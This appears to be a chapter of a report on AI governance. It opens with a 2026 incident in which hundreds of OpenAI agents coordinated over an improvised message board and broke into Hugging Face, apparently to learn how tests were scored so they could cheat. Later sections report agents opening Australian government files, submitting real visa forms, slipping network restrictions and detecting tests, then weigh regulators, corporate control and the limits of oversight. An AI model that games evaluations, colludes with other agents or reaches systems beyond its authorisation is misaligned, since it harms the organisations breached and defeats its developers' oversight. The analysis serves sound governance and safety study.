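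According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

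| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage that the agents caused; it later resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system has attacked it |
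| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the activity before OpenAI did. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity when the two companies made contact. Citing an OpenAI presentation, Simon Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

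OpenAI could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of what the team had seen in May. OpenAI also had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This claim is probably somewhat less reliable because OpenAI improved the software after it knew what to look for.

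About seven weeks passed between the first observations in May and the alert on 19 July. A government department watching from outside would probably have needed longer. If AI capability doubled every half month, as in the earlier example, it would grow about ninefold in seven weeks. A state is therefore less likely to stop a company in time if it learns only what the company tells it.

The incident also makes Cotra's fourth step easier to imagine. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. This worked because models available to everyone were good enough to analyse an attack by OpenAI's models. If one company were far ahead, victims of an attack by its models might have no adequate AI except that company's.

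OpenAI decided how much outsiders could investigate. Two METR employees, one of them Cotra, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They mainly examined the week of 7 to 13 July, and their remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies. Most public information about the missed warnings in May therefore comes from OpenAI.

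The company could also redact non-public information from METR's report, although METR says it removed nothing important without a note in the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

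A LessWrong forum comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argues that investigators should have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. If companies don't offer this, the commenter wants a law requiring it after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation.

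### Pauses without a legal order

After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. If the monitoring system raises one of its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also says it is clarifying who can stop a training run and who can approve restarting it.

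In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for its newest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and later said the restart came on 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached outside organisations during tests, said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got around network restrictions. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra was in the public rankings.

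No regulator ordered these pauses, and the companies lost time and money by them. This is evidence that companies sometimes stop without being forced to. But the pauses were fairly short and followed embarrassing failures, and nobody has seen a leading developer stop for a year while a competitor overtook it.

### Anthropic's broken or clarified promise

A written promise could commit a company to stopping before anything goes wrong. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

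Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions: tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the most demanding safeguards alone. It also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. One executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

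The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Sophie Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. They also note that it kept its existing protections. Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards that it could relax. It now promises weaker ones that it will strengthen if its competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

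Even so, Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was firm. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't have kept. They also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

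Supporters of a single careful controller hope that it would pause if it were the only company near AGI, and the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes a promise to do so. The promise covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a comparable cost, or that came with a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development and deployment until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe.

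But Anthropic would decide for itself whether it had a lead and whether its argument was strong enough. It could also change the promise. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but doesn't need the Trust's consent. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July 2026. In April it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance, and promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead.

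### Can a board hold the chief executive to a promise?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and its legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Within five days, Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board.

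The episode shows that a board with full legal authority can lose to a chief executive who has the support of staff and investors. Those employees could have chosen to support the board, but AI agents trained to obey the chief executive might not have that choice. The episode doesn't show that Altman was dangerous. An outside law firm later concluded that his conduct hadn't required the board to remove him, and the directors had explained their decision badly.

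In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the company. It dropped this plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. In the October restructuring, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Investors' profits were no longer capped. The attorneys general also obtained safeguards, largely because they could have blocked OpenAI's plans. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release, and the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits on safety questions.

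Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its mission from commercial pressure. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but they elect and remove a majority of the directors, who can.

This majority depends on a director whom the Trust doesn't fully control. According to HeadTopics, the Trust elects three of the board's seven directors, and other shareholders elect three more. The founders have a majority of those shareholders' votes. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. If the founders' three directors supported the chief executive, the Trust's three would need the seventh director's vote to dismiss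 him.

Nasdaq rules normally require an independent nominating committee, but exempt companies with a controlling shareholder. The Trust's power over the board qualifies Anthropic for this exemption. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company is using it to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

No one person controls Anthropic. Financial Express reported that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use their special share, so Dario Amodei needs at least three of the other six to agree. This limits his power, though the seven have worked together for years. The arrangement protects the public from the founders less well than it protects the company from greedy shareholders.

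### Comparing a company with a state

A company seems less likely than a democratic state to dominate everyone else, but would probably do more harm if it did. Comparing the two risks requires multiplying the likelihood of domination by the harm it would do. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates. Harm runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst possible dictatorship.

| | Chance of domination | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
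|---|---|---|---|
| **Illustration A** | | | |
| One company | 5% | 90 | 4.5 |
| One democratic state | 20% | 40 | 8 |
| **Illustration B** | | | |
| One company | 12% | 90 | 10.8 |
| One democratic state | 20% | 40 | 8 |

The company is safer in A and the state is safer in B, although A and B differ only in the company's chance of domination. The company and the state are equally risky when that chance is about 9%. Someone who expects slow progress and watchful officials might prefer A's estimate, while someone who accepts Cotra's argument and thinks a government could learn of a dangerous lead weeks too late has reason to prefer B's.

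The ranking also depends on which state has control. If a president had already dismissed the officials meant to supervise him, the harm from state control might be 80 instead of 40. The expected harm from state control would then be 16, and the company would be safer in both illustrations.

A company is unlikely to dominate partly because the state can seize it, but seizure has its own risks. Suppose that in A, there is also a 15% chance that the government seizes the company's AGI to prevent a takeover. If the government then always used the AGI to dominate everyone else, with a harm of 40, this would add 6 points and bring the company's total to 10.5, worse than the planned state project's 8. If the government did so only half the time, the company's total would be 7.5, slightly better than the state project's.

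## What makes an institution competent to govern AI

A government has to do its part well whether one project builds AGI or several do. In a note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson say they think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters much more than the number of projects. They write that the worst version of a single project would give unchecked power to a few people with great influence in the US government, and that bad regulation of several projects would waste time and safety resources without preventing disasters.

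### Competence, size, intentions and legitimacy

In *What Is Governance?* (2013), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not it is democratic. By this definition, an authoritarian state can be better governed than a democracy.

An institution can have a big budget and still be incompetent. Tax revenue is a common measure of a state's capacity because collecting taxes takes skill and the money pays for everything else, but governments can waste it. Fukuyama also mentions a poor state in north-eastern Brazil that governed very well with few resources. Competence varies a lot within a country, so it makes more sense to assess a particular agency than the US government as a whole.

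Competence is also separate from good intentions. Fukuyama judges how well officials carry out a goal and leaves aside whether the goal is good. Another political scientist, Bo Rothstein, objects that ruthlessly efficient concentration camp guards are hardly a sign of good government. Fukuyama replies that nearly all governments share some goals, such as public health and safety, and that their ability can be judged by how well they achieve those. Rothstein's objection is more serious for AGI, because competence would make a well-meaning government safer to trust with it but an ill-meaning one more dangerous.

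Legitimacy is the right to govern, which an institution can have without the ability. An elected parliament has the right to make laws about AI even if none of its members understands how developers train a model. Understanding its models, even perfectly, does not by itself give a company the right to decide how everyone else will live with them.

### Six criteria

An institution needs six things to govern AI competently:

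1. Information: it can find out what developers are doing without relying on what they choose to disclose.
2. Expertise: its staff can tell whether the information is correct and what it means.
3. Legal authority: it can demand evidence, stop a training run or a release, and punish those who disobey.
4. Speed: it can act before the facts behind its decision are out of date.
5. Independence: it can decide against the wishes of the companies it oversees, and of politicians who want a particular answer.
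6. Accountability: others can examine its decisions, make it explain them, and correct it or replace its leaders.

Other frameworks overlap with this list. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores oversight bodies on their authority, independence, resources and expertise. Its highest scores for resources go to bodies with guaranteed long-term funding and plans to recruit and keep specialists. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) says rules are not enough and institutions must be able to observe, interpret, influence and adapt. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) looks for arrangements that outsiders can verify, such as public budgets, inspections and corrective action.

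Such arrangements are only indirect evidence of competence, since an agency can have a budget and an inspection programme and still overlook important problems. Results can also mislead. Fukuyama rejects them as a measure of government quality because they depend on much besides the government. A country that has had no AI disaster may have a good regulator or may have been lucky.

Strength on one criterion can't make up for serious weakness on another. Suppose that to stop a dangerous model, a regulator must notice the danger, understand it, have the power to act, act in time and withstand pressure to back down. If it has an independent 80% chance of meeting each requirement, it will stop the model only 33% of the time. If it has a 10% chance of noticing the danger and is certain to meet the other requirements, it will stop the model 10% of the time, and giving it more legal power won't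 raise that figure.

AI developers know far more about their systems than anyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that companies rarely disclose their training data and that the leading ones use more capable systems internally than they sell. Outsiders can't easily check these companies' claims by building a similar model, because the cost of developing the best models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027.

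Information is of little use to an agency that can't assess it. Under the Basel II banking rules, large international banks had to disclose their internal risk models to regulators. According to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), the regulators lacked the technical capacity to judge whether the models did what the banks claimed, and the consequences became visible only in the 2008 financial crisis.

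Acquiring expertise can also make an agency less independent. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) points out that regulators who hire specialists have to compete with private salaries, and that those who rely on outside experts risk capture. An engineer who hopes to join Anthropic soon may be reluctant to block one of its products.

Fukuyama thinks the quality of government first rises and then falls as officials gain autonomy. Officials with too little must follow detailed orders and can't use their judgment, while those with too much begin to set their own goals, as the armed forces of Imperial Germany and Japan did when they took over foreign policy before the world wars. He would give skilled professionals more freedom and incompetent or corrupt officials less. By his reasoning, a new AI agency with few experts should not have wide powers.

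Accountability is one of the criteria for competence because an agency that nobody can correct will probably repeat its mistakes. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, follows the scholar Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into transparency, having to justify decisions, and facing consequences for poor ones. None of these requires officials to be elected. Central bankers, for example, publish minutes, testify to legislators and can lose their posts when their terms end.

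### The aviation regulator and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the kind of legal authority that many people want for an AI regulator. The FAA must approve a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States, and the agency can ground aircraft already in service. It also lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf.

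On 8 March 2017 the FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX. Its new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the airflow. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered the 737 MAX's flight-control software, MCAS, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the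 aircraft three days later, after regulators in China and Europe had done so.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". It blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The FAA had some technical experts, but better ones would not have been enough if managers were going to ignore them. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reported the committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical staff "at the behest of Boeing". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a culture of concealment and Boeing's influence over the oversight structure among the main causes.

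Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX had complied with FAA regulations. The House Transportation Committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months as proof that the regulations themselves were flawed. An AI regulator could fail in the same way if it checked that a developer had run every required test but did not know whether the tests could detect the danger.

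Relying on manufacturers is not always disastrous. The committee acknowledged that aviation had become much safer over the previous two decades, and no regulator could employ enough engineers to redo all of Boeing's work. But a regulator does need enough engineers to know which parts to check. MCAS was an obvious one because it was new and could move the aircraft against the pilots' wishes.

### The accident investigator

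The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has roughly the opposite strengths to the FAA. It has about 400 staff, compared with the FAA's 45,000 or so, but it can seize wreckage, read flight recorders and demand documents. It uses the manufacturer's engineers to help establish the facts, then does the analysis without them. It doesn't certify aircraft, so it has no earlier approval of its own to defend.

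However, the NTSB can only make recommendations. It can't make rules or ground an aircraft. After a Boeing 747 exploded near New York in July 1996, killing 230 people, the board recommended in December that the FAA require changes to keep the vapour in fuel tanks from igniting. In 2008, the FAA issued a rule requiring airlines to make the vapour less flammable. Regulators and companies do eventually adopt most of the board's recommendations, partly because ignoring public findings about a fatal crash is embarrassing.

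| Criterion | FAA and the 737 MAX | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Relied heavily on Boeing | Collects its own evidence, usually after an accident |
| Expertise | Had specialists, but managers overruled them | Strong on the causes of accidents |
| Legal authority | Could refuse approval or ground the aircraft | Can investigate but only recommend changes |
| Speed | Grounded the MAX four and a half months after the first crash | Often takes a year or more to finish an investigation |
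| Independence | Weak towards Boeing | Strong towards industry, though President Trump dismissed a board member in 2025 |
| Accountability | Congress investigated after 346 people had died | Publishes its findings and reports to Congress |

An AI version of the NTSB could have investigated the Hugging Face incident without OpenAI's permission. But it would probably have arrived after the attack, and OpenAI could have ignored its advice. The aviation system works as well as it does largely because the United States has both the NTSB to investigate and the FAA to regulate, and because society survives a crash and can learn from it. Investigating afterwards would be much less helpful if an AI system had permanently escaped human control.

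### How much AI changes while an institution decides

METR's task horizon roughly measures how fast an institution has to be. It is the time a skilled human needs to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, 1,929 days later. Over METR's full series, which starts with models from 2019, the horizon doubled about every 196 days. At that rate, it would have doubled almost ten times between the two dates and grown about 900-fold, equivalent to going from a one-minute task to a 15-hour one. The true increase may have been larger, because later readings put the doubling time at about four months.

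| Time an institution takes | Growth if the horizon doubles every 196 days | Growth if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 120 days | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.6 times | 8 times |
| 2 years | 13 times | 64 times |

At the faster rate, the horizon therefore doubles about once during a 120-day review. Suppose legislators start work on a law when the best models can do four-hour tasks, and need two years to pass it. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, models could do 256-hour tasks, or more than six working weeks, by the time the law passed.

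These numbers measure capability, not danger. A model that can do a week's programming is fairly harmless if it runs on a well-isolated computer and refuses to attack anyone, while one that can only do short tasks could do great harm by giving someone a few dangerous instructions. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, so they are weak evidence of ability in persuasion or biology. An accountant couldn't rely on a 50% success rate, but a hacker who can try ten times would succeed at least once in 99.9% of cases, if the attempts were independent.

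METR also considers readings above 16 hours unreliable, because its current set contains too few tasks that long. If a model completes nearly all of them, METR can tell that the model's horizon is long but not how long. So the measure is least reliable for the most capable models, which regulators most need to understand.

Bengio and colleagues gave a separate indication of the pace in February 2026, reporting that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The length of these tasks had therefore at least tripled in a year, doubling in less than eight months, under a stricter standard than succeeding half the time.

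Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years. A law can also rely on the wrong measure. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that models do better if they use more computing power while answering, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold. Acting early can therefore lock in a rule that doesn't work, but waiting for firm evidence leaves people unprotected in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

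Institutions can act faster by making decisions in advance. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes "if-then" triggers, which would automatically tighten access, require an independent review or suspend a system when a certain capability or pattern of incidents appeared. Officials could spend a year debating a trigger and still apply it in a day. The paper also recommends that they review the arrangements every three or six months. At the faster rate, AI's task horizon would grow 1.7-fold between quarterly reviews and 2.8-fold between half-yearly ones.

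Xavier acknowledges that he hasn't tested this framework. A trigger also depends on a reliable test. According to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. Inconclusive tests were also one of Anthropic's reasons for easing its safety policy.

How fast an institution has to be also depends on whether developers can release a model while it deliberates. If they need permission first, a slow regulator delays the release, which costs money but can be put right. If they may go ahead unless someone objects, a slow regulator may act only after the weights are public and nobody can recall them. A regulator that can withhold permission can therefore take longer, although a developer may already be using the model internally during the wait.

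### Can people oversee a system far more capable than they are?

Money, good laws and better access could probably narrow the gaps in competence described so far, but Tony Rost argues that there is a limit to how much they can help. He says theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. He calls this cognitive comparability, and thinks nobody has had to examine the assumption because it has always held.

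His argument starts from how democracies supervise experts. Legislators can't do a central banker's job, but with help from staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, judge the banker's explanations and appoint somebody else. These checks are partly independent, so a bank that hides its reasoning may still have to answer to a committee. But every check requires overseers who can evaluate the bank's performance for themselves. If an AI system were so much more capable than its overseers that they couldn't do this, all the checks would weaken together.

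Suppose three checks on an AI system each miss a serious problem 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.8% of the time, but if they all depend on understanding the system and fail together, the figure is 20%. A fourth check wouldn't help if the people running it didn't understand the system either.

Rost also distinguishes between reasoning that is hidden and reasoning that people could never follow. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a secret algorithm that predicted whether offenders would reoffend, provided the judges received warnings about its limitations. The algorithm was a simple statistical model, and outsiders could have inspected it if the company hadn't treated it as a trade secret. A law could solve that problem. Better tools might reveal the reasoning of an AI system that people can't yet interpret. Neither would help if people could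 see every step of the reasoning and still not understand it.

His main example is a superintelligence with limited authority to govern people, which is a different situation from an agency overseeing AI companies. He extends one part of the argument to oversight in general, saying that checks can fail together wherever a system's capabilities grow faster than the tools for understanding it. He admits that his case is hypothetical and that several AI systems checking each other might avoid some of the failures. He also says that if the AI's reasoning were merely hidden, one of the hardest problems would become a technical one.

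A critic could say that Rost assumes his conclusion, since he judges a superhuman system by standards that require humans to understand it. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks mostly meet the standard for accountability. This answers only part of the objection. He calls a gap in capability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the checks to work, so a radical gap undermines oversight almost by definition. Whether AI will create such a gap, and how soon, is still an open question.

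The main reply is that institutions already oversee experts they can't match. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws on administrative law, the law of government agencies. Congress relies on agencies that know far more than it does, because it couldn't do their work without completely rebuilding itself. The paper suggests that AI could even be easier to supervise than human officials, if research lets people understand why an AI system acts better than they can ever understand why a person does. Overseers could also use AI to check AI. And checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, multiplying two large numbers to confirm a factorisation is easier than finding the factors.

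This reply is convincing for AI that is somewhat more capable than its overseers, but less so for AI that is far more capable. Fukuyama explains that societies let many professionals regulate themselves because outsiders can't easily judge their work, and trust them partly because their training teaches them to serve others. A patient who can't evaluate a surgeon can ask a second surgeon, and both can lose their licences. Overseers of a very advanced AI system might have no equally capable adviser except another AI system they couldn't evaluate. Researchers also can't yet verify that training has given a model the values they intended. Basel II and the 737 MAX show that oversight can fail even when humans are overseeing other humans.

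Rost worries that a capable system might also manipulate the measures people use to judge it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to manipulate their test scores, though they were not superintelligent.

For now, an agency that governs AI mostly governs companies run by people. It doesn't have to understand a model better than the developer does to refuse to approve it, just as the FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX until Boeing explained MCAS properly. Refusing takes legal authority and independence more than expertise. But if the agency refused every system that nobody could fully explain, it would have to refuse all of today's frontier models, so it would still need experts to decide which gaps in understanding were safe to accept.

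## How existing public institutions measure up

In late November 2026, no public body could both see what frontier developers were doing and stop them. Britain's testers were the best funded but had no legal power over developers. The European Commission could fine developers or restrict their models, but it was still trying to find out what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done over the summer. The US government relied mainly on promises from developers.

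### What governments could see for themselves

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September. The agent had also reached three other systems, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report by The Guardian. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the effect on privacy minor and said the agent had apparently not obtained citizens' personal data.

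OpenAI learned of the case only in August, after at least 44 of the 84 days had passed, and then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. A legal deadline for reporting could have shortened only the second wait. If Australian law had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, and OpenAI had discovered the case on 1 August, the government would still not have heard until 4 August, 47 days after the agent opened the files.

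The agency would have had to notice the intruder itself to find out sooner. A government review found that the agency's security fell short of current best practice, according to *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics. If so, part of the problem was ordinary computer security, which a government can improve without understanding how developers train frontier models.

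Better security would probably not have caught the 20 incomplete visa applications that an Anthropic model filed with the US State Department between May and August. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had stayed secure.

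Anthropic reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. The department handles millions of visa applications a year, and anyone can start one online, so 20 incomplete forms would be easy to overlook. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites during the summer, and the Associated Press reported it in September.

European officials have had the same difficulty. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said developers had sent her staff incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

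*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent research, government testers, the developers, and the companies that rogue agents had breached. GovAI sees this as a sign of gaps in the official reporting systems, since several jurisdictions already require reports.

### The US testing centre

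The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. It has no power to block a release or require developers to submit a model, so it tests what they agree to show it.

Its staff have done good work with that access. In 2025, the centre found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. By combining them with a trick for hijacking agents, its testers could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI had at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but it fixed them within one business day of getting the report.

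But CAISSI gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The $400,000 worth of model access that METR used to investigate the Hugging Face incident would take up 4% of that budget.

The centre also lacks a permanent leader. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now also acting director.

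Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but more money would not make the centre independent if the White House decided which findings to release.

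CAISSI has stopped publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without the assessments, outsiders can't tell whether the centre is finding serious problems or whether anyone acts on them.

CAISSI still publishes guidance. On 16 October, it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) says the document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's rules or safeguards. The document also covers near misses and tells developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in whatever contains them.

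This is a sensible definition, and the Hugging Face attack fits it, but meeting the definition does not oblige a developer to report an incident.

### Executive orders, an accord and two task forces

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. If a model passes a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the first release to selected "trusted partners". Taking part is voluntary. The assessment covers cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not cross the threshold.

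The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The federation objects that no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes. It also notes that the order gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. Those reasons don't apply to the rules for deciding which companies get early access.

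Six technology companies agreed in the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to keep their AI from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Trump called these commitments "morally binding". The administration hasn't explained how it will check whether companies keep them, and the Accord sets no penalty for breaking them.

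Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael of the Defense Department. Trump said it would coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported on its charter and first meeting in mid-October. The force's recommendations are due in February 2027, about seven months after the Hugging Face attack.

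The Force quickly told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. After the visa applications came to light, Clayton said the government had told Anthropic to help the organisations affected and stop it happening again. He wants Americans to know that the government is "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026), and said the Force was considering mandatory reporting. But a presidential task force can't create a legal duty for private companies by itself. That requires Congress to pass a law or an agency to use its existing powers.

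The Force has put Michael in charge of designing the incident reporting process while his department is in court defending its decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. A company in Anthropic's position might reasonably worry that the department would use a candid report against it. Reporting would probably work better if the information went to someone with no stake in the dispute.

The Justice Department has its own AI task force, created by a memorandum of 13 October and announced on 5 November. According to the National Law Review (2026), it will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend which ones to prioritise and advise on legislation. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an investigation, bring charges or settle. They apparently don't need its approval, but the National Law Review expects the extra step to slow cases down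 and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case.

The task force has also absorbed a unit whose job was to challenge state AI laws in court, so the officials who coordinate federal AI prosecutions also help decide whether to challenge them. The memorandum's stated aims include promoting innovation "without burdensome regulation".

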